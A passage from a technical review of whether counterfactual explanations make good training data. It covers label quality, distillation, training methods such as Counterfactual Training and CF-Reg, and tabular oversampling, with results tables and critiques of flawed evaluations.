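Balashankar, Wang and colleagues come closer to isolating it in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023). They started with a sentiment classifier and 1,000 variants from Polyjuice. People labelled 100 of the variants, and the researchers compared several ways of labelling the other 900. In one, the classifier labelled them itself. In another, each variant kept the label of the original text, unless the edit involved negation, in which case it got the opposite label.

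The third option was a pairwise labeller, a second classifier trained on the 100 human labels to compare each variant with its original. It receives both sentences, the first classifier's prediction for each, and the original's correct label. If "This movie is great" becomes "This movie is supposed to be great", a classifier that sees only the new sentence may label it positive because of the word "great". The pairwise labeller can learn how adding "supposed to be" affects a positive sentence. The table gives error rates on five sets of text from other sources, so lower is better.

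| Labels for the 900 variants | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | Tweets | Rewritten IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No variants used at all | 9.2% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 15.2% | 13.5% |
| Mostly the original's label | 11.3% | 15.9% | 21.5% | 15.4% | 13.8% |
| The classifier's own prediction | 9.3% | 15.8% | 20.5% | 15.5% | 13.8% |
| Pairwise labeller | 7.2% | 13.1% | 17.2% | 13.6% | 10.3% |
| Pairwise labeller, with new variants chosen for uncertainty | 7.2% | 10.4% | 12.9% | 11.9% | 9.9% |

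Training on counterfactuals with its own labels did not improve the classifier. The pairwise labeller reduced errors on every set. The last row shows a further improvement, but it combines better labels with a better choice of sentences, so the row above it is the fairer test of labelling.

Another result shows the harm of training on the model's own labels more clearly. Balashankar and colleagues tested classifiers on Polyjuice variants they had held back, covering eight kinds of edit. A classifier trained on only the 100 human-labelled variants had an average error of 5.0%. Adding the 900 variants labelled by the model raised the average to 6.9%, and the error on edits involving negation rose from 4.5% to 13.0%.

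A model's own labels don't always do harm, as the accuracy gains in *Macro* showed. If a model is right about most of its counterfactuals, most of the labels will be correct. But it has the most to learn from the counterfactuals it gets wrong, and its own labels can't correct those errors.

### The price of better labels

People can label counterfactuals directly, as they did for Polyjuice, but the work grows with every example. The pairwise labeller needs people to label only a tenth of the examples, and Balashankar and colleagues found little further improvement when they increased that share. Polyjuice's crowd workers took a median of 10 seconds per example. At that rate, one person could label the other 900 examples in a set of 1,000 in two and a half hours. Saving that time hardly justifies training another model, though the saving on a million variants would.

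The labeller works well on kinds of edit it wasn't trained on. When Balashankar and colleagues left one kind out of the labeller's training, the final classifier's error on that kind stayed between 1.5% and 2.5%. When they left it out of the classifier's training as well, the error was between 5% and 13%. So people don't need to label every kind of edit, but the classifier still has to be trained on each one. A new language would need its own human labels. Balashankar and colleagues didn't check the quality of the labels, and they warn that errors could build up as the method explores new sentences.

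Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, use counterfactuals without human labels and ask which generation errors do the most damage. Their example is a beer review with a positive label for smell: "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic." To produce a negative counterfactual, a method should change the sentence about smell. If it mistakenly changes the sentence about taste, the result is "This beer smells great. It tastes terrible." Labeling this review "negative" for smell teaches a model to judge smell by taste.

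The method may also pick the wrong sentence but insert the right kind of text, as in "This beer smells great. It smells terrible." This review is nonsense and has no clearly correct label. Plyler and Chi show that it still does less harm, because "terrible" now describes the smell and the review no longer links taste to the label.

In their analysis, α is the share of cases in which the method replaces the wrong sentence, and β is the share in which it inserts text about the right subject. After augmentation, smell keeps (1 − α + β)/2 of its original association with the label, and taste keeps (1 + α − β)/2. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.1, smell keeps 40% and taste 60%, so augmentation has favoured the wrong signal. If β rises to 0.9, smell keeps 80% and taste 20%, even though the method replaces the wrong sentence just as often.

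They use this result in a method that replaces sentences with ones from other reviews, drawn from cases where the model was correct and most confident. They then train a new model to pick the relevant sentence, use it to make better counterfactuals, and repeat. For the smell reviews, the model chose a sentence that human annotators had also marked in 56.0% of cases before augmentation, 77.8% after one round and 93.6% at the end. For hotel cleanliness, the figure barely changed, from 55.8% to 56.0%.

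The method stopped within five rounds in every experiment, but each round requires training several models. If the first model picks the wrong sentence too often, repetition makes it worse, and the process settles on the spurious signal. The scores also measure which parts of the input the model focuses on, not how often it answers correctly.

These results make it less certain that every training example needs a correct label. A nonsensical review, such as one describing a beer that smells both great and terrible, can be useful in training if it weakens a spurious association. It would be a poor explanation, though, because people would learn little from it.

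### Being accepted and being able to repay

The same distinction matters to applicants who follow the advice. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) separates acceptance, where the model's decision changes, from improvement, where the person's real situation changes. Paying off 5 of the debt brings both, but moving to postcode A brings only acceptance. An applicant who moves gets the loan, can't repay it and may end up worse off than after a rejection.

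They point out that counterfactual explanations aim only to change the prediction, as does causal recourse, a more elaborate form of advice that accounts for how changing one feature affects others. They argue that advice should lead to improvement as well as acceptance, and that the current model's faults shouldn't limit which improvements the advice can suggest. Instead, the lender should adjust its decision system to recognise people who have improved.

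Requiring a counterfactual to describe a real improvement can be stricter than requiring it to have a correct label. Suppose careful people tend to open savings accounts and also tend to repay. A record of someone with a savings account may then deserve the label "repaid". But an applicant who opens an account only to follow the lender's explanation hasn't become more careful. Once many applicants do this, savings accounts no longer predict repayment as they did.

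König and colleagues' remedy requires either a full causal model of how the features influence one another and the outcome, or at least a diagram of which ones influence which. A lender can rarely be sure of either. An ordinary counterfactual explanation requires only the lender's predictive model.

### When the model's own label is the right one

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to copy a larger one, the teacher, usually because the small one is cheaper to run. When the explained model is the teacher, its answer is the label people want. A perfect student of the lender's model would also add 6 for postcode A, so the moved applicant with the label "repaid" is a correct and very informative training example.

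Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, use explanations this way when only a few examples are available. They ask GPT-4o to change a sentence slightly so that its label flips, and keep the result only if the teacher's prediction flips too. The student learns from the flipped label and the teacher's exact probabilities, which show how close the teacher was to the opposite answer.

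Their argument for examples near the boundary starts with logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs a probability p. How much an example helps pin down the model's weights depends on p(1 − p), among other things. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0475 when p is 0.95, so, other things being equal, an example on the boundary counts about five times as much as one the teacher is confident about. The proof assumes that the teacher has learned the true rule, in which case the two kinds of flip would coincide anyway.

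A geometric argument covers more complex models. If the student agrees with the teacher about an original and its counterfactual, both models' boundaries must cross the line segment between the two inputs. If the inputs are at most α apart, so are the crossing points. If every part of either boundary also lies within ε of such a crossing, the two boundaries are at most α + ε apart. Close pairs that cover the whole boundary therefore train a student that closely copies the teacher, and this holds even if the teacher is wrong.

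The experiments compared students trained on half originals and half counterfactuals with students trained on the same total number of originals. With eight examples, accuracy on IMDb film reviews was 83.5% with counterfactuals and 71.4% without. With 512, it was 91.3% and 91.7%. On a grammar task, counterfactuals still helped with 512 examples, with accuracy of 79.1% against 77.1%. Much of the benefit comes from the probabilities the teacher assigns to the counterfactuals, since the gains shrank considerably when Hamman and colleagues removed the teacher's probabilities.

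These experiments don't test the purest form of the exception. GPT-4o was meant to flip the true label, and the teacher's prediction had to flip as well, so most of the counterfactuals probably flipped both, and few would have resembled the move to postcode A. Hamman and colleagues also measured accuracy against the correct labels, and they acknowledge that a student can inherit its teacher's errors and biases.

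Kehelella and Dutta make the double requirement explicit for question answering. GPT-4o-mini edits a passage to support a new answer, and the teacher must then give that answer and rely on the passage to do so. To test this reliance, they compare the teacher's loss on the new answer with and without the passage. The loss is higher when the teacher assigns the answer a lower probability. They divide the loss with the passage by the loss without it, then divide the result by how well the teacher's answer matches the intended one, and keep the example if the final score is at most 0.3. If the passage lowers the loss from 2.0 to 0.4, an example with a perfectly matching answer scores 0.2 and is kept, while one whose answer matches half as well scores 0.4 and is rejected.

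With T5, the students' average score for overlap with the correct answers rose from 66.4 to 69.3, and their agreement with the teacher rose from 68.5 to 71.5. The gains were generally smaller without the check. So even in distillation, counterfactuals that the teacher answers correctly seem to be the safer choice.

This comparison makes the method look better than it is, though, because the students without counterfactuals learned from the originals about which the teacher was least certain. Kehelella and Dutta had found in a preliminary test that these are poor training examples. Training on 100 of them gave an average score of 66.0, while training on 100 originals about which the teacher was more certain gave 72 to 73. If the test used the same T5 models, as seems likely from its scores, choosing originals about which the teacher was more certain would have helped more than adding counterfactuals.

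## The case for building explanations into training

The argument about labels assumes a fixed model, but the lender can also change the model. As long as the model gives a bonus to postcode A, a search for the smallest change that flips the prediction may suggest moving there, and someone has to correct the label before training.

Suppose the lender labels the moved applicant "not repaid", adds the record to the training data and retrains. The correct label forces the bonus below 5, say to 4. Applicants with a true score of 16 can still get approved by moving, so the next search finds their records, and correcting those brings the bonus below 4. After a few more rounds, the bonus is below 1, and no rejected applicant with a whole-number score can get a loan by changing address. The same search now suggests earning more or owing less. Those changes flip the true label as well as the prediction,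 so the explanations are also good training examples.

On this view, a conflict between using counterfactuals as explanations and using them as training data comes from a fault in the model that training can remove. *Counterfactual Training* argues that developers should train the model itself to yield plausible explanations, whereas most earlier work tried to improve the search for them. A search restricted to realistic results can find them even when an unrealistic change would fool the model just as easily.

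### Counterfactuals that never get the target label

In each round of training, the method in *Counterfactual Training* draws a batch of examples, picks a target class at random for each, and alters them by gradient descent, much as Wachter and colleagues do. A counterfactual counts as finished when the model gives the target class a high enough probability, usually 0.5. The model then learns by minimising

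loss(M(x), y) + λ₁[M₊(x′) − M₊(x⁺)] + λ₂ loss(M(x″), y) + λ₃R

The first term is the ordinary loss on an original example x with its label y. In the second, x′ is a finished counterfactual, x⁺ is a real member of the target class, and M₊ is the model's raw score for that class. Minimising this term raises the real example's score and lowers the counterfactual's, even though the model has just assigned x′ to the target class.

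In a linear model, this term changes each feature's weight in proportion to the difference between the real example and the counterfactual on that feature. Suppose the counterfactual applicant has an income of 45 and a debt of 10, while a real applicant who repaid has an income of 60 and the same debt. The incomes differ by 15 and the debts are equal, so the term raises the weight on income and leaves the weight on debt unchanged. The next search will change income more relative to debt, so the counterfactual it produces will be closer to real borrowers. Once counterfactuals resemble real members of the class, the two pushes roughly cancel out.

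The third term uses x″, an unfinished counterfactual from partway through the search, when no feature has yet changed by more than a small amount. x″ keeps the original label, so training on it is a form of adversarial training. These examples take almost no extra computation because the search has already produced them. R is the sum of the squared raw scores and keeps those scores from growing without limit.

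The same mechanism can limit a model's reliance on a feature that people can't change, such as age. The method sets the real applicant's age equal to the counterfactual's, so the gap is zero and the second term doesn't strengthen the weight on age. This provably makes a linear model relatively less sensitive to age, but the proof assumes that features are normally distributed and vary independently and equally within every class.

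The experiments compared small neural networks trained this way with the same networks trained conventionally, on four artificial datasets, four real tabular datasets and the MNIST images of handwritten digits. The table shows how much closer the counterfactuals came to real members of the target class, and how often the search flipped the prediction.

| Dataset | Reduction in distance to real data | Flip rate, conventional | Flip rate, counterfactual training |
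|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | No significant change | 99% | 68% |
| Credit card default | 10% | 100% | 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 100% | 94% |
| California housing | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Concentric circles (artificial) | 59% | 51% | 100% |

A second measure, which compares the whole distribution of counterfactuals with the real data, improved by 25% to 63% on the four real tables. Accuracy under adversarial attack was also much higher than with conventional models, some of which fell almost to zero under the strongest attacks. Accuracy on ordinary test data barely changed, except on Give Me Some Credit, where it dropped substantially. *Counterfactual Training* suggests that the conventional model's score there was partly due to meaningless associations.

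The better explanations come with lower flip rates. The plausibility figures cover only counterfactuals that flipped the prediction, so on the census data they leave out about a third of the searches. If those searches would have produced the least realistic counterfactuals, their failure alone would improve the average. *Counterfactual Training* argues that the search had a fixed number of steps and that a longer one would find more flips. That could well be true, but the additional counterfactuals might be less realistic than the ones already counted.

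With age protected, people would have to change 66% less to get a different decision on Give Me Some Credit and 44% less on the housing data, but 18% more on credit card default.

The best results came from the generator ECCCo, which looks for counterfactuals typical of what the classifier has learned, whether or not they are realistic. REVISE, which uses a separate generative model to keep its counterfactuals realistic, gave smaller gains and sometimes made the final explanations less plausible. When a separate model makes the explanations more realistic, they contain fewer of the classifier's own mistakes for training to correct. An explanation may therefore be more useful for training because it is unrealistic, as long as it isn't given the target label. However, the final tests also used ECCCo, so they don't show how plausible the explanations would look with a different generator.

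Giorgi and colleagues use even less of the counterfactual, only its distance from the original. They had found that flips are easier to find near the training examples of an overfitted model, so their method, CF-Reg, rewards the model for keeping its boundary away from those examples:

L(θ) − (α/m) Σ ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖

L(θ) is the ordinary training loss for a model with weights θ, m is the number of examples, and α sets the strength of the reward. For a linear model, a formula gives the distance directly:

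‖x′ − x‖ = |s − f(x)| · ‖θ‖ / (β + ‖θ‖²)

Here f(x) is the model's current score, s is the score the search aims for, and β is the weight on staying close. For a model with a single weight of 2, a score of −4 and a target of 0, the distance is 2 when β is 0 and 1.6 when β is 1. For neural networks, the method uses a straight-line approximation around each example. The method needs no labels for the counterfactuals and never adds them to the training data. The reward also doesn't depend on the original example's label, so it pushes the boundary away from examples the model gets wrong as well as those it gets right.

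Giorgi and colleagues compared CF-Reg with three standard ways to reduce overfitting: L1 and L2, which penalise large weights, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. The datasets cover drinking water, speech sounds and two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Data and model | No remedy | Best standard remedy | CF-Reg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, logistic regression | 66.0% | 67.6% | 69.2% |
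| Water, neural network | 67.6% | 67.9% | 68.0% |
| Speech, logistic regression | 81.5% | 80.4% | 81.0% |
| Speech, neural network | 86.8% | 86.7% | 87.2% |
| Photographs, convolutional network | 66.7% | 73.5% | 74.3% |

CF-Reg beat the standard remedies every time, but only in the first row is its lead clearly larger than the variation between runs. On the photographs, its lead was 0.8 points and the standard deviation was 5.7.

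Giorgi and colleagues didn't measure the explanations after training, and CF-Reg makes them worse on proximity by design. A rejected applicant would have to raise their income further to reach the boundary. They acknowledge a trade-off between generalising well and being easy to explain with counterfactuals. The longer distance could be an improvement if the old boundary was too close, because the nearest change that flips the prediction would then be more likely to change the true label too. But they set realism aside and didn't check true labels, so their results can't show whether this happens.

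### A teacher who corrects the label

The method closest to the lender's repeated corrections comes from work on images. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, set out to correct classifiers that rely on spurious features. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner.) Their method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, works in rounds:

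1. An explanation method alters each training image until the classifier's prediction flips.
2. A teacher, who may be a person, compares the two images and decides whether the feature that determines the class has really changed.
3. If it has, the altered image gets the target label. If only something else has changed, it keeps the original label.
4. The classifier retrains on the enlarged dataset, using the ordinary loss, and the process starts again.

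Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise blond hair from photographs that include very few blond men. A search for the smallest change to a photograph of a blond woman that switches the prediction to "not blond" may give her a man's face and leave her hair unchanged. The teacher sees that the hair is still blond and keeps the label, which gives the classifier an example from the group its training data lacked. The teacher doesn't need to know in advance that sex is the spurious feature, or know anything about machine learning.

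It is less clear what happens to the counterfactuals that pass. An earlier version, *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), adds them to the training data with the target label. The 2025 paper describes the same step, but its pseudocode adds only the counterfactuals that fail, and its main automatic teacher discards those that pass. Under that procedure, the new training data consists entirely of counterfactuals that changed the wrong thing, with their labels corrected.

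The most realistic test used 1,507 images of follicles from rat ovaries. The task was to tell growing follicles from primordial ones by the layers of cells inside them, but growing follicles also tend to be bigger. A classifier that used only size would get 82% of the images right, but it would misclassify every large primordial follicle and every small growing one. Bender and colleagues therefore average the accuracy over the four combinations of size and type, which gives the size-only classifier a score of 50%.

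Each of the other four datasets had 1,000 images and a very strong link between the class and a spurious feature. The spurious features were the background behind a square, a copyright tag on photographs of smiling people, the person's sex in the blond-hair photographs, and the hospital that supplied a tissue slide.

| Average group accuracy | Original classifier | Best rival method | Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation |
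|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue slides | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

In further tests on the squares and smiling faces, the method still worked when the spurious feature predicted the class perfectly. Methods that give rare groups more weight can't help in that case, because there are no rare examples to weight.

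Most of these runs replaced the human teacher with an "oracle", a second classifier trained on additional data without the artificial spurious link. Bender and colleagues say their method was at a disadvantage because they told the rival methods which images contained the spurious feature. But access to a classifier that has already learned the task without the shortcut is a large advantage too, and few people with a faulty model will have one. They tested a human teacher only on the squares, with a weaker spurious link and a single round. The person's feedback improved the classifier, but less than the oracle's did.

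The evidence on explanations is thinner. For each round, Bender and colleagues calculate the share of new counterfactuals that the teacher accepts, which is a flip rate for true labels, and use it to choose the best version of the classifier. This share would be an ideal measure of whether the explanations had improved, but they don't report it. In the example images they show, the counterfactuals changed the background, the copyright tag or the size of the follicle before training, and the square, the smile or the cells inside afterwards. The third view predicts this change, but a few examples can't show how often it happened.

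### Teaching a model where to look

An explanation also identifies the parts of the input that matter. One method uses this information to train a text classifier to focus on the decisive words, while another uses it to train an image classifier to make predictions without the decisive regions.

Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *CREST*, start with a classifier that first selects some of the words in a text and then bases its answer only on those. To make a counterfactual, their method blanks out the selected words, about 30% of the text, and a language model fills the gaps to fit the opposite label. They then train a new classifier of the same kind on the pairs, with the loss

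L(y, ŷ) + α L(y′, ŷ′) + λ(‖z − z\*‖² + ‖z′ − z′\*‖²)

The first two parts are ordinary losses. They compare the new classifier's predictions, ŷ for the original and ŷ′ for the counterfactual, with the labels y and y′, where y′ is the label the language model aimed for. The last part concerns the selected words. The list z has a 1 for each word the new classifier selects in the original and a 0 for every other word, and z\* marks the words the first classifier selected. For the counterfactual, z′ marks the words the new classifier selects and z′\* marks the words the language model put in.

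If the first classifier selected only "boring" in "The film was boring" and the new one selects "film" and "boring", they differ on one word, which adds 1 to the penalty. If the new classifier then selects only "film" in "The film was exciting", it wrongly includes "film" and misses "exciting", which adds 2. The total penalty of 3 trains the new classifier to select the words that changed. For film reviews, λ was 0.001 and α was 0.01, so a counterfactual's label counted for a hundredth as much as an original's.

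Treviso and colleagues also tried plain augmentation with the same counterfactuals, and they measured both accuracy and explanations.

| Trained on film reviews | Originals only | Plain augmentation | Word-selection penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on IMDb | 91.1% | 90.8% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy on rewritten IMDb reviews | 91.4% | 91.6% | 92.9% |
| Accuracy on Amazon reviews | 86.0% | 86.4% | 86.8% |
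| Accuracy on Yelp reviews | 88.5% | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| Match with words people had marked (1 is perfect) | 0.673 | 0.676 | 0.690 |
| Predictions flipped by rewriting the selected words | 81.2% | 84.5% | 86.4% |

Every measure improves with the penalty, although many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The last row, the most direct measure of explanation, shows that the words the classifier selects with the penalty are more often the ones that would change its answer.

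The results for natural language inference are more mixed. With the penalty, the match with human-marked words rose slightly, from 0.774 to 0.781, but accuracy on sentence pairs that people had rewritten fell from 71.1% to 67.0%. Plain augmentation raised that accuracy from 71.1% to 71.6%. The training method that produced the best match with human explanations therefore had the lowest accuracy on small, meaningful edits, which is where counterfactuals should help.

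Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, are concerned with the opposite problem. A classifier that recognises swans only by their heads will go wrong when the head is out of view, although a person could still recognise the swan from its neck and wings. Their method uses attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input contributes to a prediction.

For a picture of a goose, the method picks a similar class, such as a coot. It then selects regions one at a time, looking for those whose removal most favours "coot" over "goose" and which still look like a goose on their own. It stops when the prediction flips or the search reaches its limit. Instead of cutting the regions out, it replaces them with a mixture of a coarse version of the image, a blurred version and its average colour. The new image keeps the label "goose", and in the best setting it counts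 for 3% as much as an original in the loss:

L(f(x), y) + 0.03 L(f(x̃), y)

The softened image x̃ must reduce the classifier's margin, the gap between the raw score for "goose" and the highest score for any other class, while the classifier still predicts "goose". If the scores for goose and coot go from 5 and 3 to 4 and 3.5, the margin falls from 2 to 0.5 and the method keeps the image. If the coot's score instead rises to 4.5, the prediction flips and the method discards the image.

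Chen and colleagues call these images counterfactual, but in the end neither the prediction nor the true label flips. The second check also removes the images that fool the classifier, whereas Bender and colleagues' method relabels and keeps them.

Accuracy improved greatly for CLIP, an image model already trained on captioned pictures, when only its final layer was trainable. It rose from 71.4% to 77.1% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and from 31.6% to 49.7% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions. Another network, ResNet-101, gained 1.6 points on renditions but didn't improve on ordinary photographs (79.0% before and 78.9% after). Two earlier methods that also use attribution to guide training barely improved on conventional training with either model. Chen and colleagues didn't measure whether the trained model was easier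 to explain.

### Do these results show that explanations are good augmentation?

*Counterfactual Training* and CF-Reg don't show that counterfactual explanations make good training data, because neither method adds a counterfactual to the data with its new label. The success of *Counterfactual Training* shows that a model can learn from its own unrealistic explanations as examples of what the target class doesn't look like. Adding the same counterfactuals with the target label, as ordinary augmentation does, would push the model's scores in the opposite direction. Ordinary augmentation might have failed on the same data, but there was no comparison to test this.

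In Chen and colleagues' work, it is unclear how much even the explanation contributed. Choosing regions with their attribution method, without the special filling, raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 31.6% to 34.8%. Adding the filling raised it to 49.7%, so most of the gain came from the filling. They did not test the same filling in randomly chosen regions. If that worked nearly as well, the method would be an effective kind of blurring that had little to do with explanation.

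Treviso and colleagues provide the best evidence for plain augmentation in an additional experiment. They kept only the counterfactuals that their first classifier gave the intended label, then added different amounts of them to the film reviews. Adding just 4%, or about 900 counterfactuals, worked roughly as well on reviews from other sources as the full method with its special penalty.

| Test data | Originals only | 4% filtered counterfactuals, plain augmentation | All counterfactuals, word-selection penalty |
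|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 76.5% | 77.7% | 77.3% |
| SST-2 | 79.8% | 80.8% | 81.1% |
| Amazon | 86.0% | 87.0% | 86.8% |
| Yelp | 88.5% | 89.8% | 89.3% |

This comparison slightly favors plain augmentation, because 4% was the best of several amounts and was chosen using these same tests. Adding all the filtered counterfactuals, equal to 85% of the number of original examples, lowered accuracy on Amazon to 85.2%. Still, if adding a few hundred well-chosen counterfactuals to the training data can achieve the same accuracy, the main reason to build them into the loss is that it produces better explanations.

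Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation does add its counterfactuals as ordinary labelled examples, and Bender and colleagues ran several controls. When a teacher accepted or rejected images at random, the classifier fell to chance, so the extra images did not help without correct labels. Another control used the same image generator to produce variations without consulting the classifier. That made no difference on three of the five datasets and raised accuracy on the other two by 4 and 12 points, far less than the full method did. This suggests that targeting the classifier's weak points matters, although this control also had no teacher checking the labels.

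The explanation method mattered as well. With the same teacher, replacing their preferred one with any of three others usually removed most of the benefit:

| Dataset | Original classifier | With ACE | With DiME | With FastDiME | With SCE (preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 51.4% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Cancer in tissue slides | 55.3% | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

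Bender and colleagues attribute the failures to searches that don't finish, produce too little variety or favour features that cover few pixels. In the squares images, the spurious background covers far more pixels than the square, so a search that favours small features may never expose the shortcut.

These controls support both the third view and the argument about labels. Explanations can be used to find the inputs the classifier is most likely to get wrong, but the correct labels have to come from the teacher. In the lender's case, someone still has to know that moving to postcode A doesn't help anyone repay a loan.

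The approach also requires permission to change the model. A lender can retrain its own model, but an auditor or a rejected applicant has to explain the one that made the decision. Training also takes longer. The convolutional network took about three and a half times as long to train with CF-Reg, and Chen and colleagues' method increased training time by about half. With *Counterfactual Training*, a convolutional network for the handwritten digits took 30 to 45 minutes to train, compared with 15 minutes for a conventional one.

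## Tests of explanation methods on tabular data

The most direct test of whether counterfactual explanations make good training data is to add the output of a generator built for explanation to a table of data, retrain a model and test the model on real cases. Few researchers have tried this. Temraz and Keane (2021), in *Solving the Class Imbalance Problem Using a Counterfactual Method for Data Augmentation*, found only a handful of papers on augmentation among the hundreds on counterfactual explanations. Several of the existing tests also seem to be flawed because synthetic cases got into the test data.

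### DiCE on income data

Hasan and Talbert trained a neural network on census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They picked 400 people at random and used DiCE to make up to four counterfactuals for each person, for a total of 1,000. To check that the counterfactuals were useful to models other than the network that had produced them, they then trained three other kinds of model: a decision tree, a random forest (which combines many varied trees) and bagging (which combines trees trained on random samples of the data).

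| Training data | Decision tree | Random forest | Bagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 78.1% | 79.99% | 80.99% |
| A fifth of the dataset | 72.78% | 75.27% | 75.72% |
| A fifth, plus counterfactuals from a network that saw everything | 77.18% | 79.72% | 80.18% |
| A fifth, plus counterfactuals from a network that saw a tenth | 76.82% | 79.01% | 80.02% |
| Only counterfactuals from the network that saw everything | 77.91% | 80.03% | 80.75% |
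| Only counterfactuals from the network that saw a tenth | 76.11% | 78.17% | 79.88% |

When the random forest was trained on only a fifth of the data, adding the counterfactuals recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. A random forest trained only on 1,000 counterfactuals did as well as one trained on the whole dataset. But the counterfactuals came from a network trained on the whole dataset, and that network also supplied their labels, so the method is close to distillation with the network as the teacher. Someone who had only a fifth of the data couldn't have trained that network.

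The network fitted to only a tenth of the data gives a fairer test, and the random forest still reached 79.01%. Hasan and Talbert don't say whether that tenth came from within the fifth used for training. If it didn't, the counterfactuals still contained information from rows outside that fifth.

The other weakness is how they describe splitting the data. They combined the counterfactuals with the real rows and then set aside 20% of the total for testing, which would put about 200 counterfactuals in the test set. Those are probably easier to classify than real rows, because their labels follow a network's rule and the training data may include other counterfactuals of the same person.

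The split could explain more than half of the gain, but not all of it. The census dataset has 48,842 rows, or 32,561 in its main file alone, so counterfactuals would make up between 9% and 13% of the test set. If the random forest classified them all correctly and did no better than before on real people, its score would rise from 75.27% to between 77.6% and 78.6%.

The models trained only on counterfactuals avoid this problem because Hasan and Talbert tested them on original rows. The best evidence is therefore the last row of the table, where the random forest gains 2.9 points. But Hasan and Talbert describe the test set as about 200 rows in one place and as a fifth of the original data in another. If it has about 200 rows, a difference of 3 points could easily be chance.

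The starting score is also suspiciously low. About 76% of the people in the census data earn $50,000 or less, so predicting this for everyone would score higher than all three models trained on a fifth of the data, assuming that fifth had the same mix. Hasan and Talbert report one score per model and no repeat runs, so some of the improvement may come from a poor baseline.

They also compared DiCE with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network generates rows and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Adding the GAN's rows to the fifth lowered the random forest's accuracy to 64.66%. Hasan and Talbert suggest that these rows resembled the real data too closely to add anything new, but that wouldn't explain a loss of more than 10 points. Generated rows whose labels didn't match their features would explain it, especially if some of them were in the test set.

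### Copying a difference between real cases

Hasan and Talbert did not address the problem of rare classes, which is the focus of most later work on tabular data. If one borrower in fifty defaults, a model can be 98% accurate by predicting that everyone will repay. One remedy is oversampling, which adds cases to the rare class until the classes are the same size.

The standard method is SMOTE, short for Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique. It picks a case p from the rare class, picks one of its nearest neighbours m in the same class, and creates a new case somewhere on the line between them:

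p_new = p + (m − p) × δ

Here δ is a random number between 0 and 1. If two defaulters have incomes of 20 and 30 and δ is 0.4, the new defaulter has an income of 24. SMOTE doesn't use data on the people who repaid, so the new case may land among them. It can also produce values that don't exist in the data, such as 1.4 children.

Temraz and Keane's alternative adapts a method that Keane and Barry Smyth had developed for explaining decisions. It looks for counterfactuals that already exist in the data and reuses them:

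1. Find pairs of real cases, one from each class, that differ in at most two features.
2. Take a case from the common class that has no such partner, and find the most similar common-class case that does.
3. Copy the unpaired case, but replace the features that differ within the pair with the values from the rare-class partner. Add the result to the rare class.

Suppose, as before, that people repay whenever their income minus their debt is at least 20. The data contains two 35-year-olds with an income of 40, one with a debt of 10 who repaid and one with a debt of 22 who defaulted. They differ only in debt. A 50-year-old with an income of 41 and a debt of 12 has no such match in the data, so the method copies that record, changes the debt to 22 and labels the copy "defaulted". The label is correct because 41 − 22 is 19, which is below 20.

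Exact matches are rare, so the method treats two values as equal if they differ by up to roughly a tenth of the feature's standard deviation. Temraz and Keane say that fewer than 1% of cases in most datasets belong to a suitable pair without this tolerance, and about 5% do with it.

This approach avoids part of the labelling problem with explanations. DiCE looks for a change that flips a model's prediction, but both outcomes in this pair really happened, so the change between them flips the true label. The new case's label is still a guess by analogy. If the 50-year-old had an income of 44, the score after the change would be 22, and the label "defaulted" would be wrong. Temraz and Keane mention that the underlying model needs to verify the new case's class, but their three steps don't include this check, and a model trained on few defaulters may not do it reliably.

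### Twenty-five datasets and a doubtful test

Temraz and Keane compared their method with SMOTE and five of its variants on 25 datasets, which they made from ten public ones by choosing different classes to compare. Seven come from a single table of measurements of abalone, a shellfish. They scored the results by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random rare case above a random common one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

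Their method had the best AUC on 21 datasets with random forests, 19 with k-nearest neighbours (which predicts from several similar stored cases instead of one), and 16 with a small neural network. With logistic regression, it had the best AUC on only 10 datasets and did worse than no augmentation on nine.

Some of the gains are enormous. One dataset separates 25 white wines with very low or very high quality ratings from 1,457 ordinary ones:

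| Classifier | No augmentation | Best SMOTE version | Temraz and Keane's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.806 | 0.839 | 0.999 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.645 | 0.722 | 0.981 |
| Neural network | 0.606 | 0.700 | 0.980 |
| Logistic regression | 0.743 | 0.714 | 0.692 |

The test probably included synthetic wines, since rearranging the values of 25 wines is unlikely to have made them almost perfectly recognisable. For the SMOTE methods, Temraz and Keane say they oversampled only the training portion of the data and tested on the rest. For their own method, they say they created the synthetic cases and that "this augmented dataset was then used for testing". They also describe searching the whole dataset for pairs.

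Balancing the classes takes 1,432 synthetic wines, which would make up 98% of the rare class. If a random forest ranked the synthetic wines perfectly and did no better than before on the 25 real ones, its AUC would be about 0.997. The reported score could therefore arise without any improvement on real wines.

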